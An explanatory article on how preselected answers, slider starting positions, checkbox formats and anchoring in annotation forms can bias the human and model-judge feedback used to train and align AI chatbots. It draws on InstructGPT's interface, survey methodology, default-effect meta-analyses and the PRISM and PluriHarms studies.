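# How default values and preset options in feedback interfaces bias the data used for alignment

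## How answers in a feedback form become training data

Developers train AI chatbots in stages. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, so it can continue almost any passage, including harmful ones. Later stages steer the model towards answers that people find helpful and away from answers they find dangerous. Much of the data for these later stages comes from forms that people fill in. An annotator, who compares, rates or labels content for training or evaluation, reads a request and one or more model responses, then clicks to record a judgment, such as that one response is better, that a response scores 5 out of 7, or that it contains violent content.

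A feedback form is rarely blank when an annotator opens it. A button may already be selected, a slider must have a starting position, and one response must appear first. A *preset* is anything the interface fills in, selects, positions or displays before the annotator answers. The *default answer* is the answer recorded if the annotator changes nothing. Annotators may leave the default answer in place, which raises its share of the results (the default effect), or move away from a value they have seen but stay too close to it (anchoring). How much either effect matters for an AI model depends on what happens to the answers after they are submitted.

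### From a click to a trained model

The best-known way to train a model on people's feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a rule for the reward in advance, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. RLHF replaces that rule with human judgement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that a person defines the objective and keeps refining it. The feedback can be a comparison, a ranking, a score, a correction or a comment in ordinary language.

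Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the simplest version into four steps:

1. Annotators rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. If several people judged the same output, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority.
3. The results train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score.
4. The language model then trains against those scores, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

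Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the last two steps and adjust the language model directly on the preference data, the records of which response a judge preferred or how highly the judge rated each one. Yes-or-no safety labels can also be used to train a safety classifier, a model that sorts requests or responses into acceptable and unacceptable. In all these cases, the training program receives the stored answer. Unless someone also stored how the answer came about, the program cannot distinguish a "No" that the judge chose deliberately from a preset "No" that the judge left unchanged.

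The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives about 0.73, meaning that a judge should pick A about 73 times in 100. Training works backwards from the recorded choices to find the scores that make them most probable, so 73 choices of A and 27 of B imply a gap of about 1. If ten of the 27 annotators who chose B had instead left a preselected A in place, the record would be 83 to 17 and the implied gap would grow to about 1.6. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the gap matters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

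Feedback forms often collect more detail than the training formula uses. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. Because the number of points was even, annotators could not record a tie, and training reduced each answer to a binary choice. An annotator who barely leans towards A and one who finds B useless therefore contribute the same record. A small push from the interface can reverse the recorded preference when an answer is near the middle of the scale, but it has no effect on answers at the ends.

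### A real labelling screen

OpenAI published its labelling interface in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, did the labelling. In the interface, they first judged each output by itself, then ranked all the outputs for the same request.

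The first screen shows a request to summarise a news article on the left and output A on the right, above seven rating buttons from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Below the buttons are eight yes-or-no questions, including whether the output fails to follow the instruction, contains sexual content, denigrates a protected class or gives harmful advice. Submit and Skip buttons, a page counter and a timer are at the top. The second screen has a tray of outputs "to be ranked" and slots from rank 1 (best) to rank 5 (worst). Annotators could give two outputs the same rank, and OpenAI encouraged them to do so when the quality was similar.

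A designer could put a preset at almost every point on these screens. (That is a statement about the layout; it does not imply that OpenAI preselected any answer.)

- The rating row could open with a 4 already highlighted. A designer who swapped the buttons for a slider would have to choose a starting position.
- Each yes-or-no question could open on "No". Eight such defaults would let an annotator certify an output as harmless with one press of Submit. Single tick boxes would have the same result, since an empty box usually counts as "No".
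- A model could propose a rating or a safety label for the annotator to confirm.
- The outputs reach the annotator in some order, both across the pages of the first part and inside the ranking tray.
- The wording of the questions, the help text beside some of them and any examples in the instructions all precede the answer.

An empty field can become a label unless the Submit button stays disabled until the annotator has answered every question. A Skip button lets an unsure annotator move on without answering, though people may seldom use it. In one labelling experiment that offered half the annotators a "don't know" option, fewer than three per cent chose it and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same. The timer collects paradata, records of how someone gave an answer, which can later help to distinguish considered answers from reflexive ones.

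The effect a preset on this interface could have on the model also depends on how OpenAI used each field. The rankings trained the reward model, while the 1-to-7 ratings and yes-or-no answers served as metadata. Annotators ranked four to nine outputs per request, and OpenAI split each ranking into all possible pairs, which gives six pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. Each output in a set of nine appears in eight pairs, so one careless placement can spoil several training examples. OpenAI then dropped ties, so a form that opened with all nine outputs tied would produce no training data for the reward model if an annotator submitted it unchanged. If the form instead opened with the outputs already ranked from first to last, submitting it unchanged would produce 36 comparisons that the annotator never made.

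### What each preset records if nobody touches it

| Preset | Example | Recorded if the annotator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected answer | "No" already chosen beside "Gives harmful advice" | The preselected answer |
| Unticked box | An empty box marked "Contains violent content" | Usually "does not contain violent content" |
| Slider position | A handle resting at 50 on a harm scale from 0 to 100 | 50, unless the form requires a movement first |
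| Suggested label | "Unsafe", proposed by a model | The suggestion if it already fills the field; nothing if the form requires a click to approve it |
| Order | Response A on the left, response B on the right | Nothing in a comparison; the displayed order in a ranking that starts out filled |
| Surrounding text | Instructions, worked examples, grey sample text in a comment box | Normally nothing |

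The right-hand column separates two problems. A preselected answer, an unticked box, a resting slider or a prefilled suggestion can add a label to the dataset that doesn't reflect any judgement by the annotator. Order and surrounding text seldom do this, but they influence the answers that annotators do give, so requiring a click before submission does not prevent their effect.

### Labelling as a kind of survey

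In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that AI developers should borrow from questionnaire designers, who worried about these matters long before anyone trained a chatbot. They use the InstructGPT annotation screen as their illustration. Like a web survey, it has a prompt, a set of closed answer choices and a button to move on. Survey respondents have to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement and fit it to the options offered. Annotators do much the same, and can take a shortcut at any of these steps.

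A labelling experiment by Kern and others, reported by Eckman and colleagues, gives the argument some direct support. Annotators marked tweets for hate speech and offensive language, with some seeing both questions on one screen and others seeing them on separate screens. The separate screens produced more labels of both kinds, and models trained on those labels did better on several measures. Survey research would have predicted the increase in labels, because people consider each option more carefully when they must answer it separately. The experiment tested question layout on content moderation data, so it does not measure a default effect in chatbot preferences. It does show that a finding about questionnaires can carry over to labels and to the models trained on them.

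The comparison with surveys is imperfect. A survey respondent answers many different questions and then stops, while an annotator answers the same few questions about item after item, often for as long as they like. Annotators also mostly judge something outside themselves, whereas survey questions are mostly about the respondent, although "which response do you prefer?" comes close to an opinion question.

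Surveys and data labeling differ most in their purpose. A pollster asks a sample of adults whether they have health insurance to estimate the share of the population without it. A developer collects labels on whether posts are offensive so that a model can learn to predict the labels of posts nobody has judged, and doesn't need the exact share of people who find one particular post offensive. Eckman and colleagues conclude that the labels on any single item need not mirror public opinion, as long as the population's views are represented across the whole dataset. A default that adds five percentage points to "No" biases the pollster's estimate. For the developer, it matters more whether the extra "No" answers are concentrated on certain kinds of content, because a model can learn that pattern and apply it to new cases.

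*The Science of Data Collection* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, also compares annotators with interviewers, who each ask dozens of people the same question and slightly bias the answers. In the paper's statistical model, the recorded label depends on the true label and a small personal error that varies between annotators and averages zero. The standard remedy for interviewer error is to employ many interviewers, so that their individual errors cancel. This does not work for presets, because everyone who uses a form sees the same preselected button, and its effect has no reason to average out to zero, however many annotators the developer hires.

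Some labelling jobs resemble polls more than others, depending on why the developer wants human answers. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply *evidence* about facts or about what a community believes, or hold some *authority* as a representative group entitled to a say in how the system behaves. When annotators stand in for the designers, the designers can compare the answers with labels they wrote themselves, and have a good chance of noticing errors caused by a misleading default. But when annotators speak for a community, there is no answer key and people ought to disagree, so a shift caused by the form looks much like a shift in opinion.

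Ambiguous, value-laden questions leave the most room for such a shift. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotation answers express no real preference, and that annotators construct others on the spot from whatever cues are available. They tested the consistency of annotators in two alignment datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. But inconsistency has many sources, and the figures do not show how much of it came from the interface. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues also accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one, rest on stable preferences.

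### How little anyone has measured

Specialists in RLHF agree that the interface matters, but they have few measurements of its effect. Lambert calls designing interfaces for preference data more an art than a science, because it is "not well-studied how subtle changes in the interface impact" the way people interact with a model. For example, he says users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. He also lists how to measure an interface's effect in the data as an open question. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists interface design, culture, expertise and fatigue as causes of variation in human judgements.

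Designers experiment with feedback forms, usually to make judging faster or better informed. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes an interface that splits long responses into separate claims and highlights them as the annotator moves the mouse, to make differences easier to spot. The clearest measurement of the effect of added information comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for which the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of preference data. When they saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and model-written notes on what to look for in each task, and 3.2 points when they could also consult search engines and strong language models.

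The material shown around a question can improve the data considerably, but it can also let a model's opinion influence the judgement. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a platform where annotators, as in InstructGPT, first score responses separately and then compare them side by side. They also see an analysis of what the user wanted, written by the model being trained. The developers include it to ground the judgements in accurate information, but if the analysis is wrong about what the user wanted, annotators start from that mistake.

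### When the judge is a model

LLM judges, which are language models that compare, rate or label outputs, increasingly fill in the feedback form in place of human annotators, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single item of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent. He reports that academic studies find the two kinds of preference data comparable, but that the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Some research favours sending difficult items to people and the rest to models. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what mix of human and model judgments was used for the latest systems.

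Models can now carry out several consecutive steps of this process. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a "gold-standard" judge model labelled about 164,000 examples to train other judges. Those judges then supplied the scores for training further models on tasks whose answers nobody can check mechanically.

The order in which a prompt presents two responses can sway an LLM judge, much as a slider's preset value can sway a person. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which uses a model to predict which of two websites a person would prefer, therefore runs every comparison twice with the sides swapped and averages the agreement with human choices over both runs. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI feedback is less noisy than human data but more biased. A judge that consistently favors the first response will repeat that bias in every label it produces,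 and each label costs a fraction of a cent.

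## Why people keep a preset answer or drift towards it

An annotator who submits a form with the preset "No" still selected may have agreed with that answer, trusted whoever chose it, or never read the question. Psychologists and economists have several overlapping explanations for why people keep a preset answer or drift towards it. These explanations lead to different predictions about when the effect grows and what would remove it. Most of the evidence comes from decisions such as pension saving, organ donation and shopping, and applies to AI feedback only by analogy.

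### Explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation is effort. Keeping a preset requires no action, while replacing it requires a click and a decision about whether to click. If effort is the cause, people should keep more presets when they are tired or hurried, and when the form makes changes laborious. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) varied how long people had to decide. Across four experiments and a meta-analysis that added four pilot studies, the default had a larger advantage when people had little time, and a trivial advantage or none when they had more. Requiring a click for every answer should also weaken the effect, because agreeing then takes as much effort as disagreeing.

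A preset can also look like advice. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call this endorsement, meaning that people assume the designer chose the default for a good reason. The effect should depend on trust, and they cite an experiment in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted the designer. Annotators have a particular reason to pay attention to this apparent advice, since the form often comes from the client who decides whether to accept their work. Telling them that the computer picked the preset at random should remove the endorsement, but keeping the preset would still take less effort than changing it.

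Another explanation is that people use the preset as a reference point. They judge the alternatives as gains or losses relative to it, and losses weigh more. An annotator who changes "safe" to "unsafe" may worry about raising a false alarm, while one who changes "unsafe" to "safe" may worry about letting something harmful through. If this explanation is right, a preset should have more influence when it looks like the existing state of affairs. Jachimowicz and colleagues, who use the term "endowment", mention a study in which merely calling a policy the "status quo" made it more attractive. Annotators should therefore be more likely to keep a preset in a field headed "current label" than in one headed "example label". But annotators don't own the labels they assign, so loss aversion probably explains less of their behaviour than it does of a pension saver's.

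Anchoring affects people who do change the preset answer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, after asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than a number produced by a wheel of fortune, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust it too little. If so, a number can bias answers even when everyone knows it is arbitrary, and forcing annotators to move a slider will not remove the bias.

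Satisficing means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in 1991 and predicted that respondents would do it more when a question is hard or when they have little ability or motivation to answer. Without a preset to keep, a satisficer may instead take the first option on the list, agree with whatever the question proposes, or choose the midpoint. Removing a preset can therefore lead annotators to a different shortcut without making them think any harder.

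### How large the effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons, covering 73,675 people, between a group that had to opt in to an outcome and a group that had to opt out of it. Making the outcome the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons where people made a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was about 27 percentage points. Both figures compare opposite presets. The shift from a blank form to a preset, which Jachimowicz and colleagues did not examine, is probably smaller.

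Results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of this variation. To explain the rest, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders read the design of each study and rate how far it was likely to involve endorsement, endowment and ease. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored high on endorsement or endowment, while ease made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence against the effort explanation, because the coders were inferring people's reasons from study descriptions and few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments do vary it, as Chile did when it replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. Most of the variation remained unexplained even when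 the model included these ratings and each study's subject area.

Results from smaller studies are also mixed. *Framing the Default* found a weak to non-existent default effect in two experiments about changing jobs and taking medication. Defaults are one kind of nudge, which is any change to how choices are presented that leaves people free to choose. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people's susceptibility to nudges depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately.

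Journals publish successes more readily than failures, which can inflate a pooled estimate. To check for this, Jachimowicz and colleagues assumed that a full set of results would be spread symmetrically and added the ones that seemed to be missing. This raised their estimate to 0.80. A separate test showed no significant asymmetry, but they advised caution because that test is prone to error when studies differ as much as these did.

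Later corrections of a wider set of studies, however, reduced the estimated effects. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, had estimated the effect of defaults at 0.62 in a meta-analysis of more than 200 nudge studies. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data and cut the average for all nudges from 0.43 to 0.04. Defaults were grouped with other changes to how options are arranged, such as their range or the effort they take. The estimate for this group fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, and they judged the evidence inconclusive. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three other methods and obtained averages between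 −0.01 and 0.08, but they exempted defaults from their scepticism.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero averages because they depend on the assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero requires many harmful nudges, which hardly appear in the published data. Under the same models, the effects in the expected direction still average between 0.26 and 0.44. None of these later analyses corrected the default studies separately. It is therefore reasonable to expect some default effect in a new feedback form, but 0.68 is not a safe forecast, and the effect in a particular form could be close to zero.

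### Two small models

Retention means leaving a preset exactly as it was without forming a judgement. Suppose that a share k of annotators do this, and that a share p of the others prefer response A. Then

P(record A) = k + (1 − k)p if the form preselects A,

P(record A) = (1 − k)p if the form preselects B.

With k = 0.1 and p = 0.6, A's recorded share is 0.64 when A is preselected and 0.54 when the other response is. The true share is 0.6, so preselecting the less popular response causes a larger error (six percentage points) than preselecting the more popular one (four).

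The imbalance is greater for rare labels. Suppose 5% of outputs are harmful and 10% of answers are presets kept without judgment. If the form preselects "not harmful", the recorded rate of harmful outputs falls to 4.5%. If it preselects "harmful", the recorded rate rises to 14.5%, almost three times the true rate. Showing each preset to half the annotators doesn't fully restore the true share. In the example with p = 0.6, the average of 0.64 and 0.54 is 0.59, because the answers of annotators who never judged are split evenly between the two options.

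The difference between the two shares is k whatever the value of p, so researchers can estimate k from an experiment. For simplicity, the model treats k as the same for both presets and every item. In practice, annotators may keep a plausible preset more often than an absurd one.

Anchoring needs another formula. Let t be the value an annotator would give on a blank form, d the preset, and w the weight that the preset receives:

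recorded value = (1 − w)t + wd.

With t = 70, d = 50 and w = 0.2, the recorded score is 66. A true 90 becomes 82 and a true 30 becomes 34, so the whole scale shrinks towards 50. The items stay in the same order, so a developer who only wants to know which of two responses the annotator rated higher may lose little. The default affects cut-offs more. If the slider starts at 0 and the developer counts anything above 50 as harmful, a true score of 60 becomes 48 and the item passes as harmless. If the slider started at 50, no item would move across that cut-off.

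The average score cannot show whether annotators kept the preset or drifted towards it. Suppose 100 annotators would all give a response 70 on a blank form. If 20 of them leave the slider at 50 and the rest answer freely, the mean is 66. If all 100 move the slider but give the preset a weight of 0.2, the mean is also 66. But retention leaves a spike of 20 answers at 50 and the other 80 at 70, while anchoring puts all 100 at 66. Requiring annotators to move the slider would remove most of the spike but would not reduce the shift caused by anchoring. Yes-or-no questions hide the distinction because both processes only change the proportion of each answer.

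Real preference data contain such a spike. PRISM is a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports clusters of scores at 1, 50 and 100, and attributes the one at 50 to participants who did not move the slider. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that the interface hid the numbers to avoid anchoring. This may have reduced the pull of round numbers, but participants could still see that the handle started in the middle. Some of the scores at 50 may also be sincere ratings of "average". Because everyone's slider started in the same place, the data cannot show which scores of 50 were sincere, or whether other scores drifted towards the middle.

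### When there is a firm judgement to protect

In the formulas, p and t stand for judgements that exist before the preset affects them. Survey researchers have long doubted that people always have such judgements. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. He called answers with no opinion behind them *non-attitudes*. Paul Slovic and other psychologists described *constructed preferences*, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. One sign that people construct preferences is that they choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. A preset can easily influence a preference that someone constructs while looking at it. People may not notice this influence, since some participants in choice blindness experiments defend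 choices they never made.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both kinds of answer in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They used a language model that represents meaning as numbers to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same annotator, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

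Both counts include differences that could be reasonable. The prompts and responses were both identical in only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs, so in the other 71 the annotator was scoring different text. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to receive a higher harm score. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, with no explanation for the difference.

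The cleanest PRISM evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the same person scored the same response to the same prompt from the same model, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Mean difference in points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
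| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

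All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk went into the first row, partly because the type of content helped guide the sorting. The table can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for their inconsistency and left out repeats that received similar scores.

Untouched sliders might explain some of the swings. The middle score for "Hello" is 50, the value PRISM recorded when a participant did not move the handle. A polite acknowledgement received 100 and 50, and a reply that echoed the user received 91 and 50. Ghafouri and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, some of their non-attitudes are retained presets, and the annotators may have had opinions that the form did not record.

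The best test of consistency in PluriHarms is its three pairs of prompts that make equivalent requests in different words. Annotators scored the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, so most were fairly consistent. But in 16.7% of cases the scores were more than 30 points apart, so a sizeable minority of answers depended on the wording. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

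Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether annotators' inconsistency affects harm judgments. For each annotator, they compared the spread of scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the spread in random groups of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half that amount. The appendix describes a simulation with five annotators per prompt, in which 17 majority labels flipped when only consistent annotators voted and 11 when only inconsistent ones did. It does not use these counts to derive the share of harm labels that filtering reversed, 18.6%. The measure may also make careful annotators look inconsistent, because separating mild from serious prompts within a theme widens the spread of their scores.

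### Replies to critics

Inattention does not fully explain these annotators' answers. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear items reliably, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. Still, someone who passes a check on one item may leave the next slider untouched.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that holds only under a particular wording. They accept that a reward model can include a separate error term for each annotator or item, which some critics would rely on to handle the problem, but they do not think this removes the need to distinguish the two. They also deny that errors reliably average out over many judgements, because the less consistent annotators in their data leaned towards lenient harm ratings.

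They respond to the complaint that repeated ratings cost too much by arguing that a small sample is enough to be useful. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede more to critics who expect human feedback to matter less as models learn from checkable answers and synthetic data, but point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still rely on it. They leave open how widespread the problem is and whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

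None of these studies varied a preset. The PluriHarms comparisons concern wording and the PRISM repeats concern time, so the 18.6% and the 13.2 points are not estimates of a default effect or of anchoring, but they do suggest where such effects might be found. An annotator with no settled view of a reply to "Hello", or of a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity, has little basis for rejecting a number already on the screen, so w should be larger in those cases than for a plainly wrong answer to a factual question.

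A firm judgement gives less protection against keeping a preset answer than against drifting towards it. If "harmless" is preselected, someone who would immediately recognise dangerous medical advice can still mark it as harmless by pressing Submit without reading it.

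## Preselected answers and unticked boxes

A preselected "No" and an unticked checkbox can both add a "no" to the dataset when the user hasn't answered the question. If the user leaves a preselected "No" unchanged, the form submits it as their answer. An ordinary web form sends nothing for an unticked checkbox, and the program that receives the form usually records "no". Yes and No buttons can start with neither selected, so that an unanswered question looks unanswered, but an unticked checkbox looks the same whether the user meant "no" or skipped the question. Making the checkbox compulsory doesn't help, because the browser then blocks submission until the user ticks it.

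### How designers set a default

Survey software makes defaults easy to add. In Qualtrics, a widely used survey tool, the designer opens a question's "Default choices" setting and marks the answers. Qualtrics's *Default Choices* suggests the feature for forms on which people update details they gave earlier, such as an address. Alchemer's *Default Answers* describes a preselected option as "merely a suggestion" that respondents can change. SmartSurvey's *Setting Up Default Answers* gives a short code for ticking several checkboxes at once. RedJade's *Pre-populate a default response* says that participants accept the default by moving on without selecting anything, and that a default on a grid of questions applies to every group in the grid.

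Labelling software has similar settings. WorkFusion's *Questions and Answers* describes separate controls for a default value, a compulsory answer and an extra option such as "I do not know" in tasks for human workers. The designer can type one default for every item or take it from a column of the input file, which a model could have filled in. The compulsory setting stops workers from submitting a task without an answer. A default presumably satisfies that check because the field is not empty, so a designer who switches on both settings may wrongly believe that every answer was deliberate.

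Neither Qualtrics nor WorkFusion describes a way to tell from the exported data whether someone chose an answer or left the default in place. WorkFusion's output file has a column for each answer, and the tool can settle disagreements between workers by majority. Two workers who both left the default in place would then count as agreeing.

### Experiments with preselected answers

No published experiment appears to have tested preselected answers against blank forms, with random assignment, among annotators comparing chatbot responses or labelling them for safety. In the nearest labelling study, *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2023), annotators sorting images chose a class 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points more often when the form proposed it. The other experiments come from surveys, games and shopping.

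The most informative survey experiment is in *Incentives in Surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2019). The researchers randomly divided 864 US residents into four groups and asked about emotions, health choices and knowledge of language terms. Participants answered by dragging a button into a box. For two of the groups, the box already contained an answer, usually one that most people would not have chosen. For example, the preset answer was "no" to whether they had felt a lot of enjoyment the day before, and "yes" to whether they had felt a lot of anger.

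Participants who saw a preselected answer gave that answer about 8 percentage points more often than those who started with an empty box, and 13 points more often on the emotion questions. Between 30% and 40% of people gave the preselected emotion answers when the box was empty, so if the rise came only from people keeping the default, about a fifth of participants left the box as they found it. These figures may overstate the effect of defaults with ordinary buttons, because participants had to drag one answer out and another in to change the default.

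The default's effect did not depend consistently on how hard the question was. The default had no effect in a health task where participants chose between living with an impairment and a treatment that might cure or kill them. It added 9 points in a similar task, where they chose between ten years with the impairment and a shorter life in full health.

Baillon and colleagues also tested whether paying people would make them more careful. Two groups, one with defaults and one without, received a bonus under a scoring system that rewards an answer when it is more common than respondents predicted. The researchers told participants that the system rewarded honesty. The bonus cut the default effect by 8 to 9 points on the emotion questions but did not significantly change it on the others, and it made no difference to answers on the form without defaults. Paying for accuracy might reduce the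 damage from a default on quick judgements, but removing the default would be simpler.

A preselected answer can also influence people who have no reason to take it as advice. *Default pull* describes an experiment in which participants decided how to divide a sum of money with another person. The option at the top of the list was already selected, apparently by accident, and changing which option appeared there could shift the average gift by 17% of the total sum. The design ruled out inattention and the effort of changing the answer as explanations. An annotator who reads every item and willingly corrects mistakes could therefore still favour an option that a programmer left selected by mistake.

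How the option is preselected matters too. *The prevalence and potential harm of defaults in online shopping* (2024), a study for the British government, tested delivery options and protection plans. Shoppers were 60% to 70% more likely to choose the more expensive option when the site had preselected it than when nothing was selected. A design that only made an option look preselected had no significant effect. However, unlike shoppers, annotators aren't spending their own money and lose nothing by correcting a label.

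### Answers carried over from an earlier interview

Some surveys that return to the same people begin with what each person said last time. This is meant to save effort and prevent spurious changes, but it can also preserve mistakes. *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) used a processing error in a German survey to study how often people correct a false record. Interviewers told 393 households that they had been receiving unemployment benefit at the previous interview and asked when it had stopped, although these households had already reported that it had stopped by the time of that interview.

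Eggs and Jäckle checked the answers against official benefit records. The reminder was wrong for 280 households, and 64.3% of them did not correct it. Where the reminder was right, because the household had failed to report a benefit the year before, 91.9% accepted it. People therefore accepted wrong reminders less often than correct ones, but most still missed the error.

Households with complicated benefit histories were the most likely to accept the false reminder. Among those with two or more periods on benefit around the time of the earlier interview, 84% accepted it, compared with 60% of the others. Acceptance was also more common when the benefit had ended shortly before that interview. Signs of low motivation, such as rounding numbers or giving the same answer throughout a list, did not predict acceptance. This suggests that attention checks would not identify everyone who accepts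 a wrong preset. But an interviewer read the reminder aloud, and the question was worded as if it were true, which probably made it harder to challenge than text on a screen.

People generally like prefilled answers, so complaints are a poor way to find errors in them. *Respondent Perceptions of Previously Reported Data* (Rodhouse and Ott, 2022) describes a 2020 test for the US Census of Agriculture in which farms were randomly assigned to web forms with or without their earlier answers filled in. About half of the respondents with prefilled forms strongly agreed that the information made the survey easier, and 4% strongly disagreed. Overall response rates were about 70% for both versions. Rodhouse and Ott did not report whether prefilling made the answers more accurate.

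### Tick all that apply, or answer each one

An unticked box is harder to interpret than a retained "No". *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) lists three possible meanings: the option does not apply, the person is undecided, or the person overlooked it. Smyth and colleagues compared lists of checkboxes with lists that required a yes or no for each item, in two web surveys and one paper survey of students at Washington State University. The questions covered facts, such as which campus food outlets students used, and opinions about the university.

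Students marked an average of 4.1 options per question with checkboxes and 5.0 with yes-or-no answers. The yes-or-no format produced more positive answers in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. It also took about two and a half times as long. Students who spent longer than average on the checkbox lists ticked 5.6 options, while the rest ticked 3.7. Smyth and colleagues take this as a sign that the quick students were not considering every option. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between formats, because ticking more options also takes more time.

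Later studies found the same pattern. *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes* (Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues, 2015) pooled earlier experiments and estimated that the yes-or-no format multiplies positive answers by 1.42. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* used a 2018 survey of 4,581 US adults to compare the formats across 12 unpleasant experiences. On average, the share reporting an experience was 8 percentage points higher with yes-or-no questions than with a list of tick boxes. For example, 52% said yes when asked directly whether a mechanic or home repairer had overcharged them, but 36% ticked that box in a list.

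Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the layout of the yes-or-no questions matters. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* reports that select-all and yes-or-no results differ by 0.05 to 1.6 percentage points when the yes-or-no questions form a grid, and by 3.1 to 24 points when they appear one after another. The 24-point difference comes from a British experiment by Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"*. But the grid results include a difference of 0.8 points for Smyth and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with their own numbers. Their questions had between 9 and 15 options, so marking 0.9 more options per question is a difference of roughly 7 points. The 0.8 figure seems to come from dividing by all 128 options in the surveys, a total given in *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply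 Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*. Without that figure, the case that grids make little difference is much weaker.

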